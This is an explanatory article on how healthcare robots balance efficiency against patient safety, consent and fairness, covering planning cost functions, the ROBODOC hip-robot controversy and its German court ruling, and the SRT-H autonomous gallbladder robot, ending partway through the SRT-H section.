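# Trade-offs between technical efficiency and ethical alignment in healthcare and clinical robots

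## What efficiency and ethical alignment mean for a healthcare robot

Healthcare robots are machines that do physical or social work in medicine and care with some degree of independence. They mill bone for hip implants, guide biopsy needles, carry supplies to wards, bring a spoon to a person's mouth and keep people with dementia company. Hospitals and care homes buy them for roughly the same reasons factories bought robots. The machines are precise, don't tire, and may save labour in a sector short of staff. But while factory robots handle parts, healthcare robots work on or next to people who can be injured or frightened, and who may not want what the robot is about to do.

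A healthcare robot's technical efficiency is how well it does its task and how few resources it uses. Engineers measure it by success rate, precision, time, path length or the staff minutes a job takes. The robot's ethical alignment is how well its actions fit the values and wishes of the people it affects, including their safety, consent, dignity and fair treatment. Much of the time the two go together, since a steadier needle is both more accurate and less painful. But when a robot can do better on one only by doing worse on the other, someone, often an engineer who will never meet the patient, has to decide how much of each to give up.

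### Kinds of robot and their efficiency measures

*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) surveys the field for lawmakers and groups robots by the help they give. Surgical robots support surgeons during operations. Assistive robots help users directly, either physically, like feeding devices, exoskeletons and lifting aids, or socially, like Paro, a robot seal that care homes use with people who have dementia. Healthcare service robots do jobs for the building and its staff, such as making deliveries (HOSPI and Relay), dispensing medicine and disinfecting rooms.

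Diagnostic robots have no separate heading in that scheme, but in practice they resemble surgical robots. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes one, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, that takes tissue samples from the prostate. It proposes a biopsy plan, which the doctor can change, and then positions the needle guide automatically.

Surgery has the widest range of efficiency measures. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists completion time, success rate, the distance an instrument travels, the force it puts on tissue and how accurately it reaches a point. The paper also describes an experiment in which a robot joined two ends of bowel in live pigs. The researchers counted stitches and stitching mistakes and measured the pressure at which the join leaked.

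The most important measure of a biopsy robot's efficiency is how far the needle ends up from its target. Delivery robots can be assessed by travel time, path length and energy use, and feeding or lifting robots by task time, failed attempts and staff time saved. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the ethics of care robots in the journal *Robotics*, uses "efficiency" to mean accuracy and effectiveness in delivering care reliably. This is hard to quantify for social robots when the care they provide is company.

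Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch warn against applying industrial standards to healthcare robots unchanged. In their view, resource efficiency and productivity are not enough to decide whether a hospital needs a robot, because the consequences for society also matter.

### The four principles, and the patient who disagrees

Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for what those efficiency measures leave out. It consists of four principles, which Boch and colleagues take as their starting point:

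- Beneficence is the duty to promote a person's welfare actively.
- Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, and the harm can be a traumatic experience as well as an injury.
- Autonomy is a person's right to make decisions about their own body and treatment.
- Justice is the fair distribution of care and of its results.

Beneficence is the reason to have a robot that lifts people out of bed. Non-maleficence means that the robot must not bruise people or make them panic. Autonomy requires that the person has agreed to the lift and can stop it partway through. Justice depends on whether the robot works as well for very heavy or very frail people as for people of average build, and whether poorer care homes can get one.

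Boch and colleagues add a fifth principle from AI ethics, explainability, which means that developers should be able to explain how a system reaches its decisions. They also note that AI ethics extends beneficence to society, the economy and the planet. This is risky in a hospital, because a robot that saves the health system money could count as beneficial even if patients get worse care. They therefore argue that gains for staff or budgets must never come with worse patient care.

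Two of the principles can also conflict in the care of a single patient, because what would do the patient good medically (their interest) may differ from what they want now (their preference). Someone recovering from a hip operation may want to stay in bed when early walking would speed the recovery. A ward routine that has everyone up by nine may suit neither the patient's interest nor their preference. Boch and colleagues hold that treatment should serve the patient's interest and that the patient's will should decide what practitioners do. They concede that the principles leave some dilemmas unresolved, for instance when nobody can tell what the patient wants.

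Robots make people's preferences harder to interpret because they help to produce them, even though the preferences are real. Boch and colleagues cite studies in which people complied more readily with instructions from a robot than from another human, which is useful in rehabilitation but worrying elsewhere. They also expect that some patients will grow attached to a robot and refuse to give it up, regardless of how it affects their health or privacy.

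The usual safeguard is informed consent, which is a patient's agreement to a procedure after hearing its nature, risks and alternatives. For care robots, Boch and colleagues propose supplementing the initial signature with questions or tests to confirm that the patient has understood, continuing access to information about the robot, and a right to stop using it at any point. If a patient cannot consent, they would turn to the family.

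### Three trade-offs in care robots

Boch and colleagues use this framework to identify three trade-offs. Their paper makes a conceptual argument without a systematic literature review, and care robots are the only case they worked through. Their list is therefore useful for deciding where to look for conflicts, but it does not measure how often each one occurs.

The first trade-off Boch and colleagues describe is between patients' interests and profit. A care robot can adapt to one person's needs, which may prevent readmissions and unnecessary procedures and so serve both. The two conflict when a provider uses robots to replace human attention, or when manufacturers build for standard, marketable units of care and leave out what experienced carers know. They cite research in which healthcare managers put patients ahead of profit, but add that pressure to do more with less may make this harder.

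The next trade-off is between autonomy and dependence. A robot that helps with dressing or eating can let someone live at home for longer. But people come to trust a reliable robot, and that trust can lead to over-reliance, isolation and a loss of agency. The conflict is mainly between two senses of autonomy, managing without another person's help and making one's own decisions, rather than between efficiency and ethics. Boch and colleagues leave the balance to case-by-case judgement, on terms that everyone involved agrees in advance. They note that some patients accept limits on their own autonomy for long-term safety.

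The trade-off between data privacy and efficiency is the most technical of the three. A robot that watches for falls must track the person continuously, and machine learning improves with more data about its user. But the cameras and microphones also record private life, and owners tend to forget that the robot is recording. Boch and colleagues suggest collecting only the data that a function requires, signalling when the robot is collecting it, and using federated learning, in which the robot learns locally and sends no patient data to a central server. Federated learning has drawbacks in accuracy, transparency and security. Boch and colleagues also cite work in which systems reached high accuracy with little training data, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

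Boch and colleagues mention a survey of 64 adults who had just interacted with companion robots. The factors that mattered to these adults in deciding whether to buy one differed from the concerns of philosophers.

### Levels of autonomy in surgery

Who settles a trade-off depends on how autonomous the robot is. The common autonomy scale for surgical robots comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which adapted the idea from self-driving cars.

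| Level | Name | What the robot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the user's commands, perhaps scaling down hand movements | Controls everything |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Gives mechanical guidance, for example by keeping a tool within set bounds | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a running suture | Starts the task, monitors it, steps in if needed |
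| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies and performs the task without close oversight | Selects or approves a strategy |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates, like a trainee surgeon | Supervises as a qualified doctor |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

At levels 0 and 1, the surgeon weighs speed against care continuously while operating by hand. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon makes that judgement once, when starting a task or approving a plan, and the software then applies the balance its designers chose until the surgeon's next decision. At level 4, the robot makes part of the judgement under a doctor's supervision.

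People apply the scale inconsistently, so a level means little without its source. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at level 0. Lee and colleagues start their own version at level 1 and put the surgeon-controlled da Vinci system there, along with most of the surgical robots that American regulators have cleared. The disagreement is wider for robots that mill bone under supervision after a surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues put these at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, published in 2026, puts them at level 4, along with laser eye surgery.

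Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure, so a robot's level of autonomy is not enough to determine it. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunction to rise as human oversight fell. However, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch object to the assumption that more autonomy means less oversight, since staff still choose the settings, position the patient and watch the operation.

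The weak point in the middle of the scale is the handover, when the robot returns a decision or physical control to a human. Nagy and Haidegger say the system has to recognise that something has gone wrong, call the surgeon as early as possible and give up control safely. They add that the surgeon may have become less aware of the situation while the robot was doing the work. They found that studies of automated surgical tasks rarely test any of this.

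### Three ways to settle a conflict

A robot that plans its own movements usually handles the trade-off with a cost function, a formula that scores each possible action so that the robot can pick the one with the lowest score.

In this invented example, a lifting robot can move a patient from bed to chair in four ways, each with a duration and a discomfort score out of 10. The last three columns give cost = time + *w* × discomfort for three values of the weight *w*.

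| Plan | Minutes | Discomfort | Cost at *w* = 0.5 | Cost at *w* = 2 | Cost at *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | **7** | 16 | 34 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | **12** | 21 |
| Third | 8 | 2.5 | 9.25 | 13 | 20.5 |
| Fourth | 9 | 2 | 10 | 13 | **19** |

All four plans are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no alternative is better on one aim without being worse on the other. Each extra minute adds some comfort. The best plan therefore can't be determined by arithmetic alone, and somebody has to set a rule for choosing between them.

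The formula above is a **weighted sum**, which multiplies each aim by a weight and adds the results. When the weight *w* is 2, sparing the patient one point of discomfort is worth two minutes. The first plan wins when *w* is below 2/3, the second when *w* is between 2/3 and 3, and the fourth when *w* is above 3. The third plan never wins, because it beats the second only when *w* is above 4 and the fourth only when *w* is below 2.

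The reason is visible on a graph with minutes on one axis and discomfort on the other. A straight line from the second plan to the fourth passes through a discomfort of about 2.33 at eight minutes. The third plan also takes eight minutes, but its discomfort is 2.5, slightly worse than the line. It therefore sits in a dent in the curve of best options, where no choice of weights will make a weighted sum select it.

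This happens in real planning problems too. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) computed paths around two obstacles, trading length against closeness to the obstacles. No setting of the weights produced some of the Pareto-efficient paths between the extremes. Weighted sums are still the most common method in robot planning, and Wilde and colleagues note that researchers also use them to model users' preferences, with weights the robot learns from demonstrations or choices. Such a model cannot represent the preference of a patient who would pick the third plan, so the robot will offer that patient a different plan whatever weights it learns.

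Weights are also hard to tune by intuition. A spread of weights can give a skewed sample of the available trade-offs, a problem that *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) addresses, using trajectory length against discomfort as an example. In the lifting example, raising *w* from 0.7 to 2.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 adds three minutes.

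A **constraint** is a limit the robot may not cross, however much efficiency it would gain. With "discomfort at most 2.5", only the third and fourth plans remain, and the robot takes the third because it is faster. A nurse or patient can discuss what the limit means. But the result depends heavily on the exact limit. A limit of 3 would select the second plan, and a limit of 1.9 would leave no plan, so the robot would need another instruction, such as to stop and call a nurse.

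A priority ordering serves one aim first and uses the next only to break ties. The robot selects the fourth plan if reducing discomfort comes first, and the first plan if saving time does. Exact ties are rare among measured quantities, so the lower aim rarely affects the choice. With discomfort first, the robot would take an extra hour to reduce discomfort by a hundredth of a point. Designers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties. If discomfort scores within half a point of the best count as equal, the third and fourth plans tie and the robot selects the faster one, which is also the plan selected under the constraint.

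Engineers can also replace the weighted sum with the weighted maximum, which scores a plan only by its worst weighted aim, here the larger of its time and *w* × discomfort. At *w* = 3 the four plans score 18, 9, 8 and 9, so the third finally wins. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof that, for every Pareto-efficient path, some choice of weights leads the weighted maximum to it. When a robot plans on a map of discrete points, the weighted sum is quick to solve, but the weighted maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper's search method ran 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ones with solutions of similar quality, though only in simulation.

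Another option is to leave the choice to a person. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) presents a planner that approximates the whole set of efficient trajectories in a single search. The person could then choose from that set, if there is time.

Ethical guidance is often vague about which rule to apply. Boch and colleagues set constraints when they insist that savings must not worsen patient care and that a human must always be able to stop the robot. But their advice to keep the patient's interests at the centre of all deliberations could mean giving those interests a large weight, treating them as a strict limit, or putting them first in a priority ordering. In the lifting example, these readings can lead to different plans for the same patient.

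### Conflicts that come from a poor measure

Some conflicts disappear once people measure efficiency properly. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that the four-minute lift tears the skin of one patient in ten, and that a nurse needs 50 minutes to dress each tear. That adds an average of five minutes per lift, which the original figure left out because it covered only the time until the patient reached the chair. The first plan now takes nine minutes with a discomfort of 6, so the second, at six minutes and 3, takes less time and causes less discomfort.

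Surgical measures have similar gaps. Nagy and Haidegger observe that completion time is a weaker indicator of quality for a robot than for a human, whose slowness often shows hesitation. A programmer can change the distance an instrument travels without much effect on the result. Success rate doesn't measure how the robot achieved the result, and an operation recorded as a success can still lead to a complication weeks later. Even death rates can mislead when people compare surgeons, because a beginner who takes only low-risk patients can have a lower rate than an expert who accepts the hard cases.

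Nagy and Haidegger rate outcome and accuracy measures highest, followed closely by force on tissue and reaction time. They scored the measures by reasoning because, they say, nobody can yet test experimentally which ones best track the quality of an autonomous system. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, likewise finds no single metric adequate and calls for a scorecard that covers technical performance, motion, safety and clinical validity.

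A poor measure can create the appearance of a conflict, but it can also hide a real one. Boch and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which some care robots use and which makes more errors with vulnerable minorities. A designer who looked only at a good average success rate would miss this disparity and see no trade-off between performance and fairness.

In the lifting example, counting the torn skin rules out the first plan. Among the other three, the faster plans are still less comfortable. If the figures are now complete, that conflict is real, and the patient, the nurse or the designer has to choose between speed and comfort because more measurement will not resolve it.

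## ROBODOC: precise hip implants, surgical harm and consent

ROBODOC was a milling machine for thigh bones and the first hip-surgery robot on the market. The American company Integrated Surgical Systems built it from an industrial assembly arm, and surgeons in Germany used it in about 10,000 operations between 1994 and 2004. It placed implants more exactly than surgeons could by hand. Caetano da Rosa (2007) nevertheless judges it a failed prototype in *Robodoc*, a history of the machine. About 200 lawsuits were still pending when she wrote.

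### From CT scan to milled bone

An artificial hip has a socket in the pelvis and a metal stem that sits inside the thigh bone (femur) and carries a ball. ROBODOC only made the cavity for the stem, which the surgeon makes with a hand rasp in the conventional operation. Surgeons used the robot for stems without cement, which stay in place because the patient's bone grows onto them, so the shape of the cavity matters.

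Before the main operation, a surgeon put metal pins into the femur, one near the hip and one just above the knee. A CT scan then produced a three-dimensional image of the bone and pins. In one early series, 12 patients had pain at the lower pin, some for as long as three months. After 1998, some surgeons used a method without pins.

The surgeon used a planning workstation called Orthodoc to pick a stem from a catalogue and move it around in the image until it fit well. The software then computed the cavity that the stem would need. A dissertation from the University of Giessen, *Frühergebnisse nach computerunterstütztem Robotereinsatz in der zementfreien Hüftgelenkstotalendoprothetik*, gives the planning accuracy as 0.1 mm. For the system as a whole, Caetano da Rosa found figures in the literature from 0.1 to 1.2 mm.

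Working by hand, the surgeon opened the hip, took the ball out of its socket and cut it off. A clamp held the femur still. The next step was registration, which matches the real bone to the plan. The plan uses the scan's coordinates, while the robot moves in its own. Because the pins have a known position in both, the computer can find the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that carry the pins from the scan to the operating room. Each point *x* of the planned cavity then lies at *Rx* + *t* in the room, and the robot cuts there. If the bone slips after registration, the robot cuts the planned shape in the wrong place.

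Milling took about 20 minutes, with a water-cooled cutter turning 70,000 times a minute. The surgeon watched the milling on a monitor and could interrupt it. But the robot could not adapt the plan during milling, and its rigid arm did not yield to resistance as a hand would. Afterwards the surgeon removed the pins, inserted the stem and closed the wound. Surgeons still prepared the socket by hand.

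### Why German hospitals bought it

Surgeons expected the robot's precision to make implants last longer for two reasons. They thought bone would grow onto a stem faster and better the more closely the cavity fitted it, and that an exactly positioned stem would carry the body's weight in an ideal way. They also hoped to avoid the cracks in the femur that can occur in the conventional operation. The assumption that precision makes joint implants durable was common at the time, but nobody had demonstrated it scientifically.

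There was little evidence from patients. The developers had operated on 26 dogs and then on ten patients in a pilot study, and three American hospitals ran a randomised study with 140 patients between 1992 and 1994. The US regulator, the FDA, did not approve the robot. German law did not require clinical trials before a new device went on sale, and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland certified ROBODOC in 1994. Caetano da Rosa (2008) points out in *Operationsroboter* that the main criterion was whether the device was safe, and nobody had to prove that it benefited patients.

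The BG Unfallklinik, an accident hospital in Frankfurt, became the first German buyer of ROBODOC when it signed a contract in May 1994. The robot cost over a million marks, or about €511,000. Regional television and newspapers celebrated it as a great American innovation. Caetano da Rosa argues that this coverage worked as advertising and may have pushed other hospitals to buy a robot as proof of their excellence. About 60 other hospitals bought one, but most of them performed fewer than 100 operations with it, compared with 4,931 in Frankfurt.

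The Frankfurt hospital told patients on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot and that they could put their full weight on the new hip the day after surgery. It did not add that this was also possible after conventional operations. Martin Börner, who performed the first hundred ROBODOC operations there, said that patients were asking for the robot, and they probably were, given what they had seen on television. Some specialists objected early, and a German working group on joint replacement warned against robotic operations at a press conference in 1999, but the critics did not prevail.

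### The Honl trial

In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) tested whether the better fit helped patients. They knew of no prospective study that had shown this. They randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC (74) or conventional surgery (80), used the same implant model in both groups, and examined patients at three, six, twelve and twenty-four months.

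| Measure | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Mean angle between stem and femur | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Mean operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Robotic attempts abandoned | 13 of 74 (18%) | not applicable |
| Patients with a dislocated hip | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Second operation for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

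As its makers had promised, the robot set implant stems straighter and left patients' legs closer to equal in length. Patients in the ROBODOC group also had better hip function scores on one scale at six and twelve months and on another at twelve months, but by two years the groups no longer differed on any of the three scales that Honl and colleagues used. Far more of the ROBODOC patients had dislocated their new hip, meaning the ball had come out of the socket, and eight had needed another operation.

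Honl and colleagues' counts of dislocations and second operations exclude 13 patients whose surgeons finished by hand after the robot failed. This weakens the figures, because trials normally keep patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned, since cases in which a machine fails may differ from the rest. Even on the assumption most favorable to the robot, that none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate would be 11 of 74, or 15%, about four times the rate after hand surgery. The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, however. Honl and colleagues report a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference, while a standard chi-squared test on 11 of 74 against 3 of 80 gives about 0.02.

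The paper lists its evidence as level I, the highest grade. An outside appraisal, OrthoEvidence's *Robotic-assisted hip arthroplasty no better than manual implantation* (2014), puts it at level 2, which seems reasonable for one fairly small trial with one implant model. The trial is still much better evidence than the hospitals had when they bought the machine. Honl and colleagues concluded that the technology needed further development before anyone could justify its widespread use.

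### Muscle damage and later results

Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on damaged muscle. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn gluteus medius tendon. This muscle runs from the pelvis to the greater trochanter, the bony knob at the top of the femur, and keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg. The muscles around the hip also help hold the ball in its socket.

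The robot needed a wider opening than a surgeon using a rasp did, and its cutter moved in a straight line into the top of the femur, close to where the gluteus medius attaches. As early as 1997, the surgeon Michael Nogler gave a talk to ROBODOC users on the problems of cutting through the trochanter. Ludwig Zichner, a Frankfurt orthopaedic surgeon who reoperated on several ROBODOC patients, told Caetano da Rosa that patients had lost a good deal of soft tissue to the milling.

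The explanation is plausible, but the trial does not prove it. The surgeons saw the tendon only in patients who had come back with a dislocation or a limp, and the manual group had no such repeat operations for comparison. Some of the other 53 ROBODOC patients may have had the same tear without symptoms. The limp does suggest that the muscle was involved. Erna-Maria Götz, who chose the robot in 1997 after watching a health programme on television, had irreparable muscle wasting afterwards. She walked with a Trendelenburg limp, in which the pelvis drops to one side because the gluteus medius no longer holds it up. Doctors estimated that she had lost 80% of her ability to walk.

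In April 2004 the medical advisory service of the German health insurers published a review of 60 publications on ROBODOC. It found no proof that the robot was better than surgery by hand, and a tendency towards more complications, including dislocations, nerve damage and infections. Schräder, who wrote the review, then examined 44 cases of alleged malpractice in *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc® für die Begutachtungspraxis* (2005). He found the usual range of hip implant complications and none specific to the robot.

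This does not clear the robot, because a hip that dislocates after robotic surgery looks the same as one that dislocates after surgery by hand. If the robot makes dislocation four times as common, only a comparison of rates can show it. That mattered a great deal in court, where each patient had to prove her own case.

Other results favour the robot. Schräder lists a gait analysis of 25 ROBODOC patients by Bach and colleagues (2002), which found no functional impairment. Surgeons in Osaka compared 75 hips milled by the robot with 71 rasped by hand and followed them for at least five years. The robot group had more consistent leg lengths. It also had less stress shielding, the bone loss that occurs when the stem takes over load from the femur, and this difference grew between the second and fifth years. Clinical scores in the robot group were slightly better at two and three years but not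 at five. Precision therefore had a lasting effect on the bone, but the advantage in function was temporary in both the Osaka study and the Honl trial. Five years is too short to find out whether the stems last longer.

### What the court said patients must know

In September 1995 a woman had a ROBODOC operation that took five and a half hours. The implant's stem fitted exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve, and she had trouble moving her leg and foot from then on. She sued the hospital and two of its doctors and lost in two courts. She then appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, which decided the case in 2006 (*VI ZR 323/04*).

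The court first held that using ROBODOC was not in itself malpractice. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly compared its expected benefits and its foreseeable and suspected drawbacks with the standard treatment, and the comparison justifies the new method for the patient's good. Her lawyers had not shown that the hospital's comparison was faulty. Their argument that the method had been experimental relied on new facts, which the court could not consider at that stage. The length of the operation did not show a mistake either. Setting up the robot took time, and an expert witness thought that five and a half hours could well be necessary. The surgeon also had to rebuild the roof of the socket, expose the sciatic nerve and cut through almost 15 cm of fat.

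The court went further than the lower courts on consent. It held that choosing a treatment is primarily the doctor's job, but when several equally good treatments carry different risks or burdens, doctors must tell the patient about them. The hospital had met this duty by telling her that the robotic method was new and explaining its advantages and drawbacks known at the time.

That was not enough, because a new method may also carry risks that nobody knows about yet. With a standard treatment, a doctor need not mention that unforeseen complications are always possible, since this would only confuse and worry the patient. But when a method is new and not generally established, the doctor must tell the patient unmistakably that it may carry unknown risks. The patient can then weigh an old method with known risks against a new one with promised benefits and partly unknown risks. The hospital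 had not given this warning, so its explanation was inadequate.

She also argued that the hospital should have told her that a longer operation raises the risk of nerve damage. The court did not decide this point. Doctors generally have to pass on warnings from credible medical experts, and the standard can be stricter for a new method. Even then, they need not report conjecture unless it has become solid enough to matter for the patient's decision. In 1995 no representative studies compared the two methods. A study that found more nerve damage after ROBODOC surgery appeared only in 2003.

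The patient still lost her case. Two doctors had told her before the operation that it could damage nerves, and one had described in detail what this would do to her leg. They were describing the conventional operation, but the court did not think this mattered. The duty to inform exists to protect patients from harms they have not accepted. She had accepted the risk of nerve damage, which was the harm she suffered, so the hospital was not liable for failing to warn her about other, unknown risks.

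The rule has some merit, because without it any gap in the explanation would make a hospital liable for every complication, including those it had explained properly. But it fits this case awkwardly. The patient accepted the risk of nerve damage as doctors knew it from conventional surgery, and nobody yet knew whether the robot made that risk larger. Had she been warned of this uncertainty, she might have chosen the conventional operation. The ruling gave future patients a right to such a warning, but she received no compensation for not having had one.

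Erbsen (2006), in *Aktuelles Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs*, a short legal commentary, observes that a general but unmistakable warning has to suffice because nobody can describe an unknown risk in detail. The patient learns that there may be unknown risks, but not how likely they are. In the subtitle of *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, Buchner (2006) asks whether new methods call for explanation by the doctor or preventive control. Under preventive control, someone with more information checks the method before any patient has to decide whether to consent.

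Certifying a device does not remove the need for the warning. The same division of the court later heard a case about a plastic spinal disc. According to *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), an article on liability for new methods, the court held that a treatment can still count as new when the device already carries the European CE mark.

### Consent and evidence since then

The debate is still not settled. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, searched eight databases in January 2023 and found 66 publications on the ethics of surgical robots already in use. They were surprised to find so little debate about a technology with such a long history. They rated only 21 of the 66 as higher quality, meaning both peer-reviewed and rich in content.

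Authors agree that benefit to the patient is an important criterion for using a robot, but disagree on whether the benefit exists. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite hopes for fewer complications, shorter hospital stays and more precise work, along with several authors who doubt that the evidence supports these hopes in specific cases. One of them, Decker, warns against applying a result from one kind of surgery to another. Scheetz and Dimick see little robust evidence that robotic surgery is better than keyhole or open surgery. These doubts complicate consent, because a surgeon can't explain a robot's advantages to a patient if specialists disagree about whether there are any. Authors in the included literature were still discussing informed consent in 2019, as well as surgeons' financial conflicts of interest.

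Most of this concerns robots that a surgeon controls, unlike ROBODOC. Surgeons have used the most common one, the da Vinci, in about 8.5 million procedures. The review left out papers that discussed only hypothetical systems, such as fully autonomous ones. It therefore shows that the evidence is disputed even for robots that leave the surgeon in charge, but it can't settle how much to tell a patient about a robot that cuts by itself.

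### Precision was the wrong measure

Patients have hip replacements to walk without pain and avoid another operation, and by that measure hand surgery did better than ROBODOC in the Honl trial. Hand surgery was also 25 minutes faster and did not need a million-mark machine, while the robotic system broke down in 18% of attempts. By these measures, the safer operation was also the more efficient one. Efficiency and patient safety conflict mainly if efficiency means an accurate fit, because ROBODOC fitted implants more accurately but injured patients.

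Some of the trade-off remains. A leg-length difference of almost a centimetre is a real drawback of the conventional operation, and a patient might reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid it. But the extra risk may not have been necessary. The plan on the workstation specified a cavity in bone and set no limit on damage to muscle. A surgeon who stopped using the robot wherever the cutter could not safely get past the tendon might have kept some of the precision with less harm, though the trial did not test this.

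The robot's defenders have a better argument, which is that the right measure, how long implants last, was impractical to obtain. Caetano da Rosa estimates that comparing robotic with manual hips would take about 15 years, longer than any manufacturer could finance. Insisting on such evidence will keep new methods from patients who might benefit, and the court itself called new methods indispensable for medical progress.

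This justifies using fit as a stand-in for durability, but not ignoring other outcomes. In a trial of 154 patients, dislocations and limps appeared within two years, and German hospitals had been using the robot for nine years when the trial was published. They could have run such a trial before adopting the robot. They gained patients and prestige from the machine, while the patients bore a risk that at least one hospital had assured them did not exist. The interests of hospitals and patients were in ethical conflict, and a better measure of efficiency would not have changed that.

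### What became of the robot

Press coverage turned critical in January 2003 with an article in *Der Spiegel*, and Götz founded a patients' group that campaigned to have the robots switched off. More television reports followed, and a health insurer commissioned the review that appeared in April 2004. On 4 May 2004 the German device regulator also published a critical statement, and hospitals shut down all their hip robots. Börner later said that the robots might still be in use if patients had not protested publicly.

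Some patients received five-figure settlements. Lawyers also sued the manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems, in California, where the court declined the case in 2005 because German doctors had operated on German patients in Germany. The company shrank from 120 employees in 2000 to 14 in 2007. CASPAR, a German competitor that had reached 33 German hospitals, had already failed commercially.

The technology survived elsewhere, and by 2008 a company named after the robot was active in the United States, India, Korea and Japan. American regulators have since cleared bone-milling robots. Some newer hip robots no longer seem to make operations longer. *Robotic-assisted total hip arthroplasty yields enhanced surgical and clinical outcomes* (2019) compared 113 robotic with 109 manual operations at seven centres. Both types took about 80 minutes, and patients in the robotic group left hospital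 after an average of 0.96 days, compared with 1.59 in the manual group. The study did not assign patients at random, so healthier patients in the robotic group could explain part of the difference.

German hospitals also have robots for joint surgery again. BVMed, the association of German device manufacturers, calls them "robotic assistance systems" and credits them with faster recovery, less pain and fewer complications. This view is more confident than the one Haltaufderheide and colleagues found in the literature. In a leaflet on robotic knee replacement, the BG Unfallklinik Frankfurt am Main (2025) assures patients that its surgeons can continue without the robot at any time. It also tells them that more precise placement, together with the newest implants, will probably make artificial knees last longer.

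## SRT-H: autonomous gallbladder surgery and the surgeon's control

ROBODOC milled a shape that a surgeon had planned in advance, in bone that a clamp held still. A robot can't follow a fixed plan like this in soft tissue, which stretches and slides when an instrument pulls on it. A robot that cuts soft tissue by itself has to keep adjusting, so the surgeon who starts it cannot know exactly how the robot will move.

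In July 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical described a robot for autonomous gallbladder surgery in *Science Robotics*. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot succeeded on eight pig gallbladders outside the body without a human taking over. The developers hope such robots will ease a shortage of surgeons. But the robots can do this only if surgeons spend less time on each operation, and the patient bears the risk if nobody notices a mistake.

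An earlier robot from Johns Hopkins, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), sewed bowel in a live pig in 2022. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. Its endoscope, the camera that looks inside the body, combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light to find the markers. SRT-H works from ordinary colour video and runs on the da Vinci, which many hospitals already own.

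### How SRT-H chooses its movements

SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. It consists of two neural networks, which engineers call policies because each one turns camera images into a decision about what to do. The high-level policy chooses an instruction in words, and the low-level policy turns the instruction into motion. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes the cycle:

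1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope.
2. It outputs a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right. It also outputs a correction flag, which is either on or off.
3. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction. If the flag is off, it receives the task instruction.
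4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

The project website for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the cycle correcting an error. The clip applier reaches around both tubes when it should take only one. The high-level policy switches to a corrective instruction, the arm moves, and the applier closes on a single tube.

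Both policies learned by imitation. The training recordings, published in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), contain more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. The demonstrators also deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, such as those that follow a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. The developers used these recovery recordings to teach the system when to turn the flag on.

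The Robot Report writes that SRT-H learned from videos of university surgeons, but Hansen and colleagues write that two research assistants without clinical jobs performed the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. SRT-H therefore copied the hand movements of people who had learned one part of one operation, so a supervising surgeon should not assume that its movements reflect a surgeon's judgement.

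Corrections matter because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. SRT-H's part of the operation has 17 tasks. If each succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 would succeed in 84% of operations (0.99^17). At 95% per task, the figure falls to 42%. The developers decided they could not prevent every error, so they trained the robot to recover from small ones.

### The test on eight gallbladders

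To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon first frees two tubes from the surrounding tissue: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The surgeon closes each tube with clips, cuts between the clips, and then separates the gallbladder from the liver.

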